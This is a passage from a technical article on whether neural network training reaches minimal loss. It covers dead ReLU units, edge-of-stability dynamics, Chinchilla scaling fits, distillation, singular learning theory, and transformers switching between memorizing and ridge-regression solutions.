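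*Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) proves more generally that, for ReLUs and other units whose output is constant over some range, every local minimum of a network reappears in all larger networks, with the same outputs and therefore the same loss. It also shows that networks with one hidden layer can have a hierarchy of local minima with different losses. None of these results show how often training ends in a bad local minimum.

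### Units that never switch on

A ReLU that is off for every possible input is called dead. Small changes to its incoming weights leave its output at zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent doesn't change them. A dead unit in the first layer stays dead throughout training.

Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, use this to limit the chance that training ever reaches the lowest loss. For a network with H hidden layers (at least two) and at most m units in each, they prove that

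P(reaching the lowest loss) ≤ P(the lowest loss is 0) + the smaller of D and (1 − q^(m(m+1)))^(H−1)

Here D is the probability that fewer than three first-layer units start out dead, and q, usually 1/2, is the probability that a given parameter starts out negative.

The theorem only applies where some training loss is unavoidable, so it doesn't conflict with the theorems about very wide networks. If a network can fit all its training data, the first term on the right is 1 and the bound rules nothing out.

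D matters because dead units could be used to lower the loss. If the loss is above zero, the network must be wrong about some example. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, three spare ReLUs can form a narrow spike that corrects the output on that example without changing it on any other. A network with three dead units and a loss above zero therefore can't have the lowest loss. Do and colleagues prove that the same holds for more inputs and more layers.

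The last expression covers the case where a whole layer is dead. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so if all the weights and biases (constants that each unit adds to its sum) of the next layer are negative, every unit in that layer outputs zero and the network gives the same output for every input. A layer of m units that receives m inputs has m(m+1) parameters, so they all start negative with probability q^(m(m+1)). This can happen in any of the H − 1 layers after the first.

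With two units per layer, each later layer has a 1/64 chance of starting out dead in this way. In a network with 100 hidden layers, the chance that none of the 99 later layers starts out dead is (63/64)⁹⁹, or about 21%, so at least 79% of runs miss the lowest loss. With ten units per layer, the chance falls to 2⁻¹¹⁰ per layer, and this almost never happens.

In wide networks the first layer matters instead. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(wx + b) on a single input x between −1 and 1. It is dead if b is negative and larger in size than w. If w and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, the unit has a 1/4 chance of being dead. Among 100 such units, about 25 will be dead, and the chance of fewer than three is about 2 in 10 billion.

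This result depends heavily on having only one input. With ten inputs, b has to outweigh all ten weights combined, which happens for roughly one unit in 150,000. The table gives the bound for four networks, assuming their lowest loss is above zero.

| Inputs | Units per layer | Hidden layers | Bound on the chance of reaching the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 21% |
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2 in 10 billion |
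| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | above 99.99%, so no real limit |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2 | about 5% |

Even the last row requires an unusual dataset. A network with a million hidden units can fit any million distinct examples exactly, so the lowest loss would be zero unless the dataset had more examples than that. For data with thousands of inputs per example, such as images, the first-layer bound would matter only at extremely large widths. Failure could still be more common than the bound implies, because a unit that is off for every training example gets no gradient, even if some other input would switch it on.

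The theorem also assumes a fully connected ReLU network, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, with one output and squared error. No two training inputs may be identical, and the biases must start at random values, whereas many engineers start them at zero. The optimizer must not change a parameter whose gradient has always been zero. SGD meets this condition, as does Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The learning rate can take any value, even a negative one, so the failure must already be determined at the random starting point.

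Do and colleagues stress that SGD may still train networks successfully by reaching a loss slightly above the minimum. Their theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, and a network with 25 dead units out of 100 may do almost as well with the other 75. Jentzen and Riekert mention proofs that, in simplified settings, gradient methods reach local minima whose loss gets closer to the lowest possible as networks become wider. So for some networks that can't fit all their data, these results refute the claim that training reaches the lowest loss, but not the claim that it gets close.

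Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) extend the argument to expected loss in a companion paper, *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*. They prove that any fully connected network whose units have a flat stretch, as ReLUs do, has some chance of never reaching the lowest expected loss. The only substantial condition on the data is that the best prediction depends on the input. The proof relies on dead layers, so spare parameters don't rule out failure. They call this conclusion rather weak because it doesn't give the size of the probability. In a network with 100 layers of 100 units, the chance that all the parameters of some later layer start out negative is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. Failure becomes nearly certain only in networks that are extremely deep for their width.

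*Convergence of Adam in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) claims that Adam reaches a true global minimum from any starting point, under four conditions that it describes as realistic. One condition concerns the regions of parameter space in which a fixed set of ReLUs is on. It requires the minima of any two regions to be connected by a path along which the loss never rises more than a small amount ε above the lowest loss. Since the path includes its endpoints, every region's minimum must itself be within ε of the lowest loss. A region with a dead layer generally violates this condition, so the theorem excludes by assumption the failures that Do and colleagues describe.

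Restarting training is a more practical remedy for an unlucky start. Jentzen and Riekert (2022) prove that gradient descent with many random starts can bring the expected loss as close to zero as desired. The number of starts, the number of steps and the network's width must all grow while the step size shrinks. The proof also assumes that a suitable global minimum exists and that the data follow piecewise polynomial formulas. The result supports the strict reading for the best of many runs, which is a weaker claim than one about a typical run.

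### Global minima that generalize badly

The networks that memorized random labels could not do well on new images, because their labels had no pattern to learn. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2020) showed in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* that even when the labels are correct, SGD can reach a global minimum that does poorly on new images.

In one experiment, researchers trained standard image networks on randomly labeled images until the networks had memorized them. They then trained those networks on the correct labels, and trained other networks on the correct labels from an ordinary random start. Both groups fitted the correct training labels, but the networks that had first memorized random labels did much worse on new images. The final stage of training used the same images, labels and loss function for both groups, so the difference came from the starting point.

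The starting point also decided the outcome in the earlier example with two weights, but that example gave no way to tell which solution was right. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the correct answers for the new inputs were known, so they could measure that one solution was worse. A network can therefore reach the lowest training loss and still be far from the lowest expected loss, even on an ordinary task.

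The result is also evidence against a popular explanation for why ordinary training usually avoids bad global minima, which was that the noise in SGD steers it towards simple solutions. SGD's noise did not help the networks that started from memorized random labels. When Liu and colleagues added explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, the bad start no longer did any harm. With such a penalty, training lowers the sum of the loss and the penalty, so it can favor a network with slightly higher training loss.

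## Does training stop at a minimum?

Unlike overparameterized networks, language models train on far more text than they could memorize, and engineers decide when to stop training. The step size and the length of the run both affect whether it ends at a local minimum, or near the lowest loss.

### The stability limit

Gradient descent can settle at the bottom of a valley only if its steps are short enough for the valley's curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Take the parabola L(x) = ½ax², which has curvature a and its minimum at x = 0. The slope at x is ax, so one step with step size η (the learning rate) gives

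new x = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

On a parabola with curvature a, each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies x, the displacement from the minimum, by 1 − ηa. If the curvature is positive and below 2/η, this factor is between −1 and 1, and x shrinks to zero. If the curvature is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so every step jumps across the minimum and lands further away than it started. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. A curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9 and the steps converge, but a curvature of 21 gives a factor of −1.1, and after 50 steps x is more than a hundred times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

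The curvature of a network's loss depends on the direction, and the most sharply curved direction sets the limit. Researchers call the curvature in that direction the sharpness.

The earlier one-parameter curve with two valleys shows how this can make the minimal-loss assumption fail. The curvature is about 8.9 at the bottom of the deep valley and 7.1 at the bottom of the shallow one. With η = 0.25, the curvature limit is 8, so gradient descent can settle in the shallow valley but not in the deep one. If it starts near the bottom of the deep valley, it ends up alternating forever between w ≈ −1.16 and w ≈ −0.83. Its average loss is then 0.124, compared with about 0.005 at the bottom, and the slope has a magnitude of about 1.34 at both points, so it never reaches a stationary point.

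### Training at the edge

Many proofs about gradient descent assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η, which would make every step lower the loss. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) and found that it usually doesn't stay below this limit. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient over all the training examples at every step. In a small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, the sharpness rose to the limit, 2/η = 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked.

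The loss started falling again, with many small rises along the way, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. On a parabola, the run would have diverged. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and they found it in many kinds of network, including a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained on text. When they cut the learning rate partway through a run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit.

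Engineers could avoid the edge of stability by taking tiny steps, but training would be very slow. For one standard image network trained on all of CIFAR-10, the sharpness rises from about 6 to over 2,200 if nothing limits it. Training with a step size small enough to stay stable throughout would take at least 16,622 steps, whereas a run with η = 0.16 finished in 329.

The exact 2/η rule applies only to full-batch training. With SGD, the sharpness doesn't always settle at one value, but larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Sharpness also rises less in wider networks, the kind that the convergence proofs in the previous section cover. Cohen and colleagues didn't know why sharpness rises.

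A later paper explains why training at the edge doesn't blow up. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, suppose that the weights are swinging around an average position, and that they are currently a distance x away from it along the most sharply curved direction, u. If S is the sharpness, the gradient at the weights' actual position is roughly

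gradient at the average position + xS·u + ½x² × (gradient of S)

The second term changes sign whenever x does, so it averages out. The third contains x², so it always has the same sign and moves the weights slightly towards lower sharpness at each step. Wider swings make this effect stronger. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink, and the sharpness can start rising again.

The same thing happens in the two-valley example. The bottom of the deep valley is at w ≈ −1.036, but the average position of the bouncing run is about −0.995, where the curvature is 7.9, just under the limit.

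Averaging out the swings gives a smooth path that Cohen and colleagues call the central flow. The average loss during training is then approximately

loss at the average position + σ²/η

where σ² is the variance of the swings. The second term comes from the parabola, since a displacement x adds ½Sx² to the loss and S is about 2/η. For the two-valley run, the loss at the average position is 0.012 and the swings add 0.113, for a total of 0.125, which is very close to the true average of 0.124. Nearly all of this run's excess loss comes from bouncing between the valley's walls, and a smaller learning rate would remove it.

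Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss along the central flow never rises, even when the actual loss does. They compare it to the loss that engineers get after lowering the learning rate at the end of a run. Their derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training, but the flow predicted the paths of long runs in several types of network, though less accurately at large learning rates. The flow also takes a different path from training with tiny steps, because it stays in regions where the sharpness is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The learning rate therefore affects the inductive bias as well as the speed of training.

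Training at the edge of stability can still end at a minimum. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a simple function on which gradient descent goes through the same oscillations and then converges to a point whose sharpness is slightly below 2/η.

### When the loss settles but the weights don't

Training loss can level off before the weights reach a minimum, where the gradient would be zero. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) estimated the gradient of the full training loss while training a 101-layer image network on ImageNet. They used the usual schedule, dividing the learning rate by ten every 30 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). Between these cuts the loss settled, but the gradient stayed roughly the same size instead of shrinking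 towards zero.

Since the gradient wasn't zero, the network wasn't at a local minimum. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the steps were too large or the run too short. They tried constant learning rates from 0.1 down to 0.001 and found that the smaller ones led to larger gradients. They also extended one run to 300 epochs, but it made no clear progress after about the fiftieth. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved the same way.

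They explain the flat loss by proving that, under fairly weak conditions, the average change in loss per step goes to zero even if the weights keep moving, much as the two-valley run has a constant average loss while w jumps back and forth. They also prove that if a run has settled like this away from stationary points, a small enough learning rate will make the next step lower the loss on average. This fits what happened on ImageNet, where the loss dropped again after the learning rate was cut. The network and images hadn't changed, so the loss had settled above a level that training could reach.

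On CIFAR-10, where the network could fit all its training images, the gradient did go to zero. The local reading is therefore most accurate in the same overparameterized cases that favor the strict reading.

*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) points out that some statistics of the learned function can settle even when the network's weights keep moving. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024), Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa trained a network with only 83 parameters to tell three species of iris apart, and found signs that the weights follow regular or chaotic paths depending on the learning rate. A chaotic path is very hard to predict, because two runs that start almost identically soon have quite different weights.

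### Language models

The most direct evidence on language models comes from Cai, Huang and colleagues, in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026). They examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pre-training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. They found that throughout pre-training the loss curved downward in at least one direction (negative curvature), so these models weren't at a local minimum.

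The models weren't near a steep drop either. After the early part of training, their strongest downward curvature was less than about a tenth of their strongest upward curvature. Many runs were also at the edge of stability, as Cai and colleagues adapted the concept for SGD and Adam. Negative curvature was common across the settings they tried, but runs were no longer at the edge of stability when the batches were small enough or the learning rate had fallen far enough. So the bouncing can stop before a run ends even though the model hasn't reached a local minimum.

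Measuring curvature directly takes too much computation for larger models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, used less computation by measuring how far the weights can move in the direction of the next training step before the loss goes up. They applied this test to checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The curvature fell early in training, then rose through the rest of pre-training and the shorter stage that followed.

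The stability limit predicts this, because a lower learning rate allows higher sharpness. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) likewise found that lowering the learning rate raises estimated sharpness in five language models. The pattern extends beyond Adam. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a suitably redefined sharpness also levels off with Muon, a newer optimizer, in models of up to a billion parameters.

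In OLMo-2's final stage, the learning rate fell steadily to zero. At a learning rate of zero, the weights stop moving however large the gradient is, so the fact that they stopped doesn't show whether the model has reached a stationary point.

### How much loss is left

A language model that isn't at a local minimum could still have a loss close to the lowest possible. The usual way to estimate the distance is the earlier scaling formula,

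L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with N parameters, D training tokens (the short pieces that text is divided into) and an irreducible loss of E. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to over 400 training runs and used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of those results from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got

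L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla's size and data, the second term is 0.081 and the third is 0.075, so the predicted loss is 1.974 nats. (A nat is like a bit but uses natural logarithms.) Unlimited data would remove the third term, which is about 4% of the loss. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token would then rise from 13.9% to 15.0%.

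With Hoffmann and colleagues' own constants, the third term is 0.142, almost twice as high. The difference arose because the program that searched for the best constants stopped before it had converged, although it had only five numbers to find. The resulting formula gave a recommended ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula gives about 20, which matches the results of their other two methods and the ratio they used to train Chinchilla.

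In most of the tests in *Skaling* (2026), a rival formula predicted losses more accurately than the corrected formula, and on one large set of runs it more than halved the error when extrapolating to more data. The practical advice has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it still applies after various changes to the original analysis.

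If E is about right, no model of any size could have an expected loss more than 8% below Chinchilla's, which is similar to the 7% for Kimi-K2-Base. So the near-minimum reading is true of expected loss to within 8%. But 8% is a large difference in language modeling. By the same formula, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens has a loss of 2.173. Chinchilla's loss is only 9% lower, although it took about a hundred times as much computation to train. We therefore can't predict much about what a model has learned just by knowing that its loss is within 8% of the minimum.

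The formula describes the loss that training has reached at various sizes, not the lowest loss that a network with N parameters could have. Some setting of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters might therefore have a loss below 1.8172 + 0.081, even though no amount of ordinary training would find it.

### Why developers stop while the loss is falling

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, because every token passes through every parameter. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who wants more training tokens has to use a smaller network. The table applies the corrected formula to three ways of dividing Chinchilla's compute budget between parameters and tokens.

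| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 320 | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 1.25 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |

The middle row has the lowest loss. A 70-billion-parameter network would keep improving after 1.4 trillion tokens, but a developer with more computation to spend would do slightly better by enlarging both the network and the dataset. Developers who want to use computation efficiently therefore stop training deliberately before the network has finished improving. This is evidence against the strict reading, but it doesn't show that gradient descent got stuck.

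Developers also pay to run a model after training, and a small model costs less to run, so they have a reason to train small models well past 20 tokens per parameter. Kalra and colleagues report that OLMo-2 7B was trained on 4 trillion tokens before its final stage, which is about 570 per parameter and nearly 30 times the compute-efficient amount. This is an example of how far past that point developers are willing to go, though one open model isn't enough to establish what is typical in 2025 and 2026.

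If the corrected formula applied to OLMo-2, which had different training data, the loss from limited data would fall from 0.175 at 140 billion tokens to 0.051 at 4 trillion. OLMo-2's developers had planned the decline in its learning rate for 5 trillion tokens, but ended this run at 4 trillion.

### What distillation shows

The B/D^β term in the scaling formula can't separate the effect of a lack of data from that of a failure to optimize. Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so more tokens also mean more training steps, unless the batches get larger.

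Distillation looks like a way to tell them apart. A small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token, instead of learning only from the token that came next. If the student ends up with a lower expected loss than ordinary training on the same text would have given it, then better parameters existed and ordinary training did not find them. This is why Turner cited distillation as evidence that loss constrains training only loosely.

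Distillation can beat ordinary training even when ordinary training optimizes perfectly, so its advantage doesn't by itself show a failure of optimization. Suppose a learner sees 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and minimizes its training loss perfectly. It will predict the share of heads it saw, which will typically be off by four or five percentage points, and its expected loss will average about 0.007 bits above the minimum. A learner whose teacher tells it the true probability has no excess loss, because the teacher passed on information that was missing from the 100 flips.

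*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge and colleagues, suggests that the information a teacher supplies matters a great deal. In its formula, the student's loss approaches the teacher's as the student's size and training data grow without limit. Under the ordinary scaling formula, the loss instead approaches the irreducible loss E, which is lower than the loss of any real teacher. With enough parameters and text, ordinary training would therefore reach a lower loss than distillation, as one would expect if the teacher mainly makes up for scarce data. This doesn't rule out that a student of fixed size misses better solutions.

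The same paper describes a "capacity gap", where making the teacher more capable eventually makes the student worse. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) found that the best teacher was about two and a half times the size of its student. The student's small size can't fully explain this, because with unlimited text and perfect optimization, no teacher could be better than a perfect one. A perfect teacher would give the true probabilities, so the student parameters that matched them best would also have the lowest expected loss. If stronger teachers do harm, the student must have too little text, or its training must be failing to find the best match.

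A student with the same architecture as its teacher makes a cleaner test, because copying the teacher's weights would give a perfect match and so reach a global minimum of the student's training loss. Stanton and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) and found that training often missed that minimum. Students often made noticeably different predictions from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them exactly, and difficulties in optimization were a key reason. Yet the students that matched their teachers more closely didn't always do better on new data.

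## When a simpler solution wins over a lower-loss one

The comparative reading predicts that if solution A has a lower loss than solution B, training is more likely to produce A. Distillation and early stopping test this poorly, because nobody knows the losses of the solutions a language model might have learned instead. A better test needs two known solutions with different losses, and some reason to expect training to produce the higher-loss one, perhaps because it is simpler.

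### The price of complexity

A Bayesian learner starts by giving every setting of a network's parameters some probability, called the prior. After each example, the learner multiplies each setting's probability by the probability that setting gave the example, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. If a setting has an average loss of L nats over n examples, the updates multiply its probability by e^(−nL) before rescaling.

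The learner compares two regions of parameter space by adding up the probabilities of all the settings in each. A region whose best setting is slightly worse can therefore have the higher total if it has many more settings that are nearly as good as its best one.

The size of this effect depends on how the loss rises around the best setting. If it rises as the square of the distance, then after n examples only settings within a distance of about 1/√n still have much probability. If the loss rises this way in d directions, the volume of that region shrinks as n^(−d/2). If a parameter can change without affecting the loss, the region doesn't shrink in that direction.

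The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total before rescaling, so a Bayesian learner favors the region with the lowest free energy. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, extends this reasoning to models such as neural networks, where many settings can produce the same outputs. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give its main approximation:

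free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n

L is the loss at the region's best setting, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the region's effective complexity. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies singular learning theory to neural networks, explains λ with sums of squares in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares, however many parameters the model has, so ten squares give a λ of 5. The earlier loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² has two parameters but only one square, so its λ is 1/2.

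If the simpler of two solutions has a loss that is 0.001 higher and a λ that is 10 lower, the higher loss adds 0.001n to its free energy and the lower λ subtracts 10 ln n.

| Examples (n) | Cost of the extra loss | Saving from simplicity | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 69.1 | Simpler |
| 10,000 | 10 | 92.1 | Simpler |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115.1 | Simpler |
| 117,000 | 117 | 116.7 | About even |
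| 130,000 | 130 | 117.8 | Lower-loss |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138.2 | Lower-loss |

The switch is abrupt. At 100,000 examples the learner favors the simpler solution by nearly 4 million to 1, and at 130,000 it favors the lower-loss one by about 200,000 to 1. These odds come from the earlier formula for the joint reading, with β = n and a bias ratio of n raised to the difference in λ. The comparative reading is therefore true for a Bayesian learner only if it has enough examples.

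For a large network, even trillions of training tokens don't guarantee that a small advantage in loss will outweigh a difference in complexity. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If each token counted as a separate example, a loss advantage of 0.001 would total 1.4 billion, and ln n would be about 28. A higher-loss solution would therefore need a λ about 50 million lower to make up for that. Such a difference is possible because λ can be as high as half the number of parameters, which for Chinchilla is 35 billion.

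The approximation omits smaller terms, which can matter when n is low. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the approximation to raise the alignment concern that a learner with limited data may favor a simpler behavior that approximates the intended one, even if the intended behavior has the lowest loss. Their argument assumes that SGD behaves somewhat like a Bayesian learner, and that more training steps have an effect like that of more examples. Murfet says that nobody has rigorously justified this assumption, and that its relevance to very large models is unclear.

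### How Bayesian is SGD?

SGD starts at one setting of the parameters and follows a noisy gradient from there. This differs from a Bayesian sampler, which would produce each setting with its posterior probability, regardless of where it started.

Adding the right amount of random noise to each step of gradient descent turns it into a Bayesian sampler, a method known as Langevin dynamics. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that this method would land in each local minimum with a probability proportional to the total posterior probability of the valley around it. But *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that reaching these probabilities would take an unrealistically long run. It also judges that ordinary training probably does not sample from the posterior in real networks.

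The noise in SGD also has the wrong shape for sampling from the posterior. It comes from differences between batches, so it can vanish in some directions and places. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) solves a case in which SGD ends up confined to a line in a space with many dimensions. The posterior gives some probability to every part of that space, so SGD's distribution and the posterior are as different as possible by a standard measure.

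However, two procedures could choose very different parameters and still learn similar functions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared functions instead of parameters. They trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones until it made no errors on its 10,000 training images. They then recorded its answers on 100 new images and treated each of the about 10³⁰ possible patterns of answers as a function. They repeated the training a million times and also drew a million samples from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior.

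SGD and Bayesian sampling found 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples, and a few dozen of them made up 90% of each. The average error on the new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the inductive bias comes from how the network's parameters map to functions, and that SGD itself makes a smaller difference.

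The agreement is impressive, but the approximation to the posterior is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and 100 images give only a coarse description of a function. The experiment also kept only networks with no training errors, so it measures which function SGD finds when candidates fit the training labels equally well. It provides little evidence about whether a simpler function can win over one that fits better.

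Later experiments on ordinary finite networks gave conflicting results, which *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fit all its training examples, and found that such networks did worse on new data than networks trained with SGD. This method is so slow that they could use at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues used larger datasets and a technique from molecular physics, and found that typical low-loss networks often did as well as SGD-trained ones or better.

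Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They trained networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on 30, 300 or 600 images. They couldn't list every combination of weights, so they used a random walk that becomes less likely to revisit a level of accuracy the more often it has been there. They used its visits to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. SGD's advantage over a randomly chosen network that fit the training images perfectly generally shrank as the number of images grew.

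So SGD's own biases matter more when data are scarce, and it resembles random sampling more closely as data accumulate, at least at this scale. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) offers a theory that would fit this pattern. It models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, and concludes that SGD's distribution is a posterior with a rescaled loss, adjusted for which regions SGD can easily reach from its current position.

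### Learning regression from a list of tasks

The best test of the comparative reading is a problem where researchers can write down two solutions and calculate the loss of each. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) set up the first version of this problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

They gave a transformer a sequence of up to 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight random numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights, called the task, stay the same throughout a sequence, but the transformer never sees them. It has to predict each y from the new x and the earlier pairs. This is in-context learning, because the model works out the task from its input without changing its parameters.

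Before training, the researchers drew M tasks at random from a bell curve and fixed the list. Every training sequence used a task from the list, with new inputs and new noise. A transformer could then do well in two ways:

- The memorizing estimator compares the pairs it has seen with all M tasks on the list and averages the tasks, giving more weight to those that fit better.
- Ridge regression ignores the list. It finds the weights that best fit the pairs, with a penalty on large weights, and is the best possible method when tasks can come from anywhere on the bell curve.

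An example with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the list contains only the tasks −1 and 2, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the first pair is x = 1, y = 0.8. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 0.8/(1 + 0.25) = 0.64. The memorizing estimator assigns task 2 a probability of about 97%, since 0.8 is closer to 2 than to −1, and estimates the weight as 1.92. The memorizing estimate is better in training, where the true weight must be −1 or 2, but ridge regression is far closer on a new task with a weight of 0.7.

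The memorizing estimator has the lowest possible expected loss on any finite list of training tasks, so the comparative reading predicts that transformers will learn it or get as close to it as they can.

With lists of up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing estimator. With longer lists, they became more like ridge regression, which gave them a higher training loss than the memorizing estimator's but much better predictions on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformers just needed more training by giving them more sequences from the same list. For lists of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training made them less like ridge regression. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect reversed, and extra training made them more like ridge regression.

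At 32,768 tasks, even the shortest of these runs included nearly 4,000 sequences per task. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long didn't change that. The researchers also blurred the memorizing estimator to mimic a network that stores each task imprecisely. The transformers still did better than this version on new tasks, so imprecise memory alone doesn't explain their behavior.

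Two further results suggest that complexity matters. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, lowered the threshold. Adding layers to the small transformer, or making them wider, raised it, meaning that larger networks memorized more readily.

### Solutions that come and go

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed similar models through training. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps each. With 16 to 128 tasks, the models first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it toward the memorizing estimator. Their loss on new tasks fell, then rose.

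| Tasks on the list | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behavior at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge regression |
| Unlimited | 150,000 | Ridge regression |

The model trained on 64 tasks behaved most like the higher-loss solution at about step 9,200, but ended up at the lower-loss one. Whether the comparative reading is right about this model therefore depends on when training stops, and developers of language models stop training while the loss is still falling.

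Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern with free energy. When the list is short, the memorizing estimator has a much lower loss and a lower λ, so nothing favors ridge regression. As the list grows, there is more to memorize, and the memorizing estimator's advantage in loss shrinks because a long list closely approximates the bell curve. For lists of intermediate length, the simpler solution should win early and lose later, as in the worked example above.

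They then tested this by estimating λ for the trained models from how much the loss rises when the weights move randomly near their trained values. The estimates for memorizing models increased with the number of tasks and passed the estimate for ridge regression at around the list length where the models began to approach ridge regression first. Unexpectedly, the estimates stopped rising above 32 tasks, possibly because those models had not fully memorized their lists.

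The theory also doesn't explain the results for long lists of tasks. It predicts that the memorizing estimator will always win eventually, but models with 362 or more tasks reached ridge regression and stayed there. Carroll and colleagues considered several explanations, including that the network was too small to memorize well enough, needed more training, or had lost some of its ability to change, but they didn't reach a conclusion. Storage alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, because a list of 362 tasks contains only 2,896 numbers and the network has 2.65 million parameters. However, the network must also compare the input with every task.

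This gap matters because the comparative reading is about solutions that the same network could represent. If no setting of the network's parameters comes close enough to the memorizing estimator to beat ridge regression, then the results for long lists don't refute that reading. The middle range is better evidence, because the models there spent thousands of steps near a worse solution before they eventually memorized, so a better one was available to them.

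### Predicting the switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same idea into numerical predictions. They studied regression along with two other problems: guessing the mix of colored balls in an urn from a sequence of draws, and labeling an item by comparing it with labeled examples. In each one, a transformer could memorize the training tasks or use a general method. After N training steps, their formula is

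log odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α) × (loss advantage) − (complexity penalty)

The loss advantage is how much lower the memorizing method's average loss is on the training tasks. The complexity penalty is the difference between the two methods' compressed sizes, after each is raised to a power β. A method's compressed size is measured by writing it as a computer program and compressing the program and its data with ordinary compression software. The formula treats the transformer's predictions as a blend of the two methods' predictions, weighted by these odds.

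They fitted only α, β and γ to the transformers' behavior, separately for each of 72 combinations of problem and network settings, with 11 training runs per combination. In regression, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average, including under conditions not used for fitting. It did about as well on the other two problems, by somewhat different measures.

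The formula also predicts when a transformer will switch from the general method to memorizing. Setting the log odds to zero gives

N = (complexity penalty / (γ × loss advantage))^(1/(1−α))

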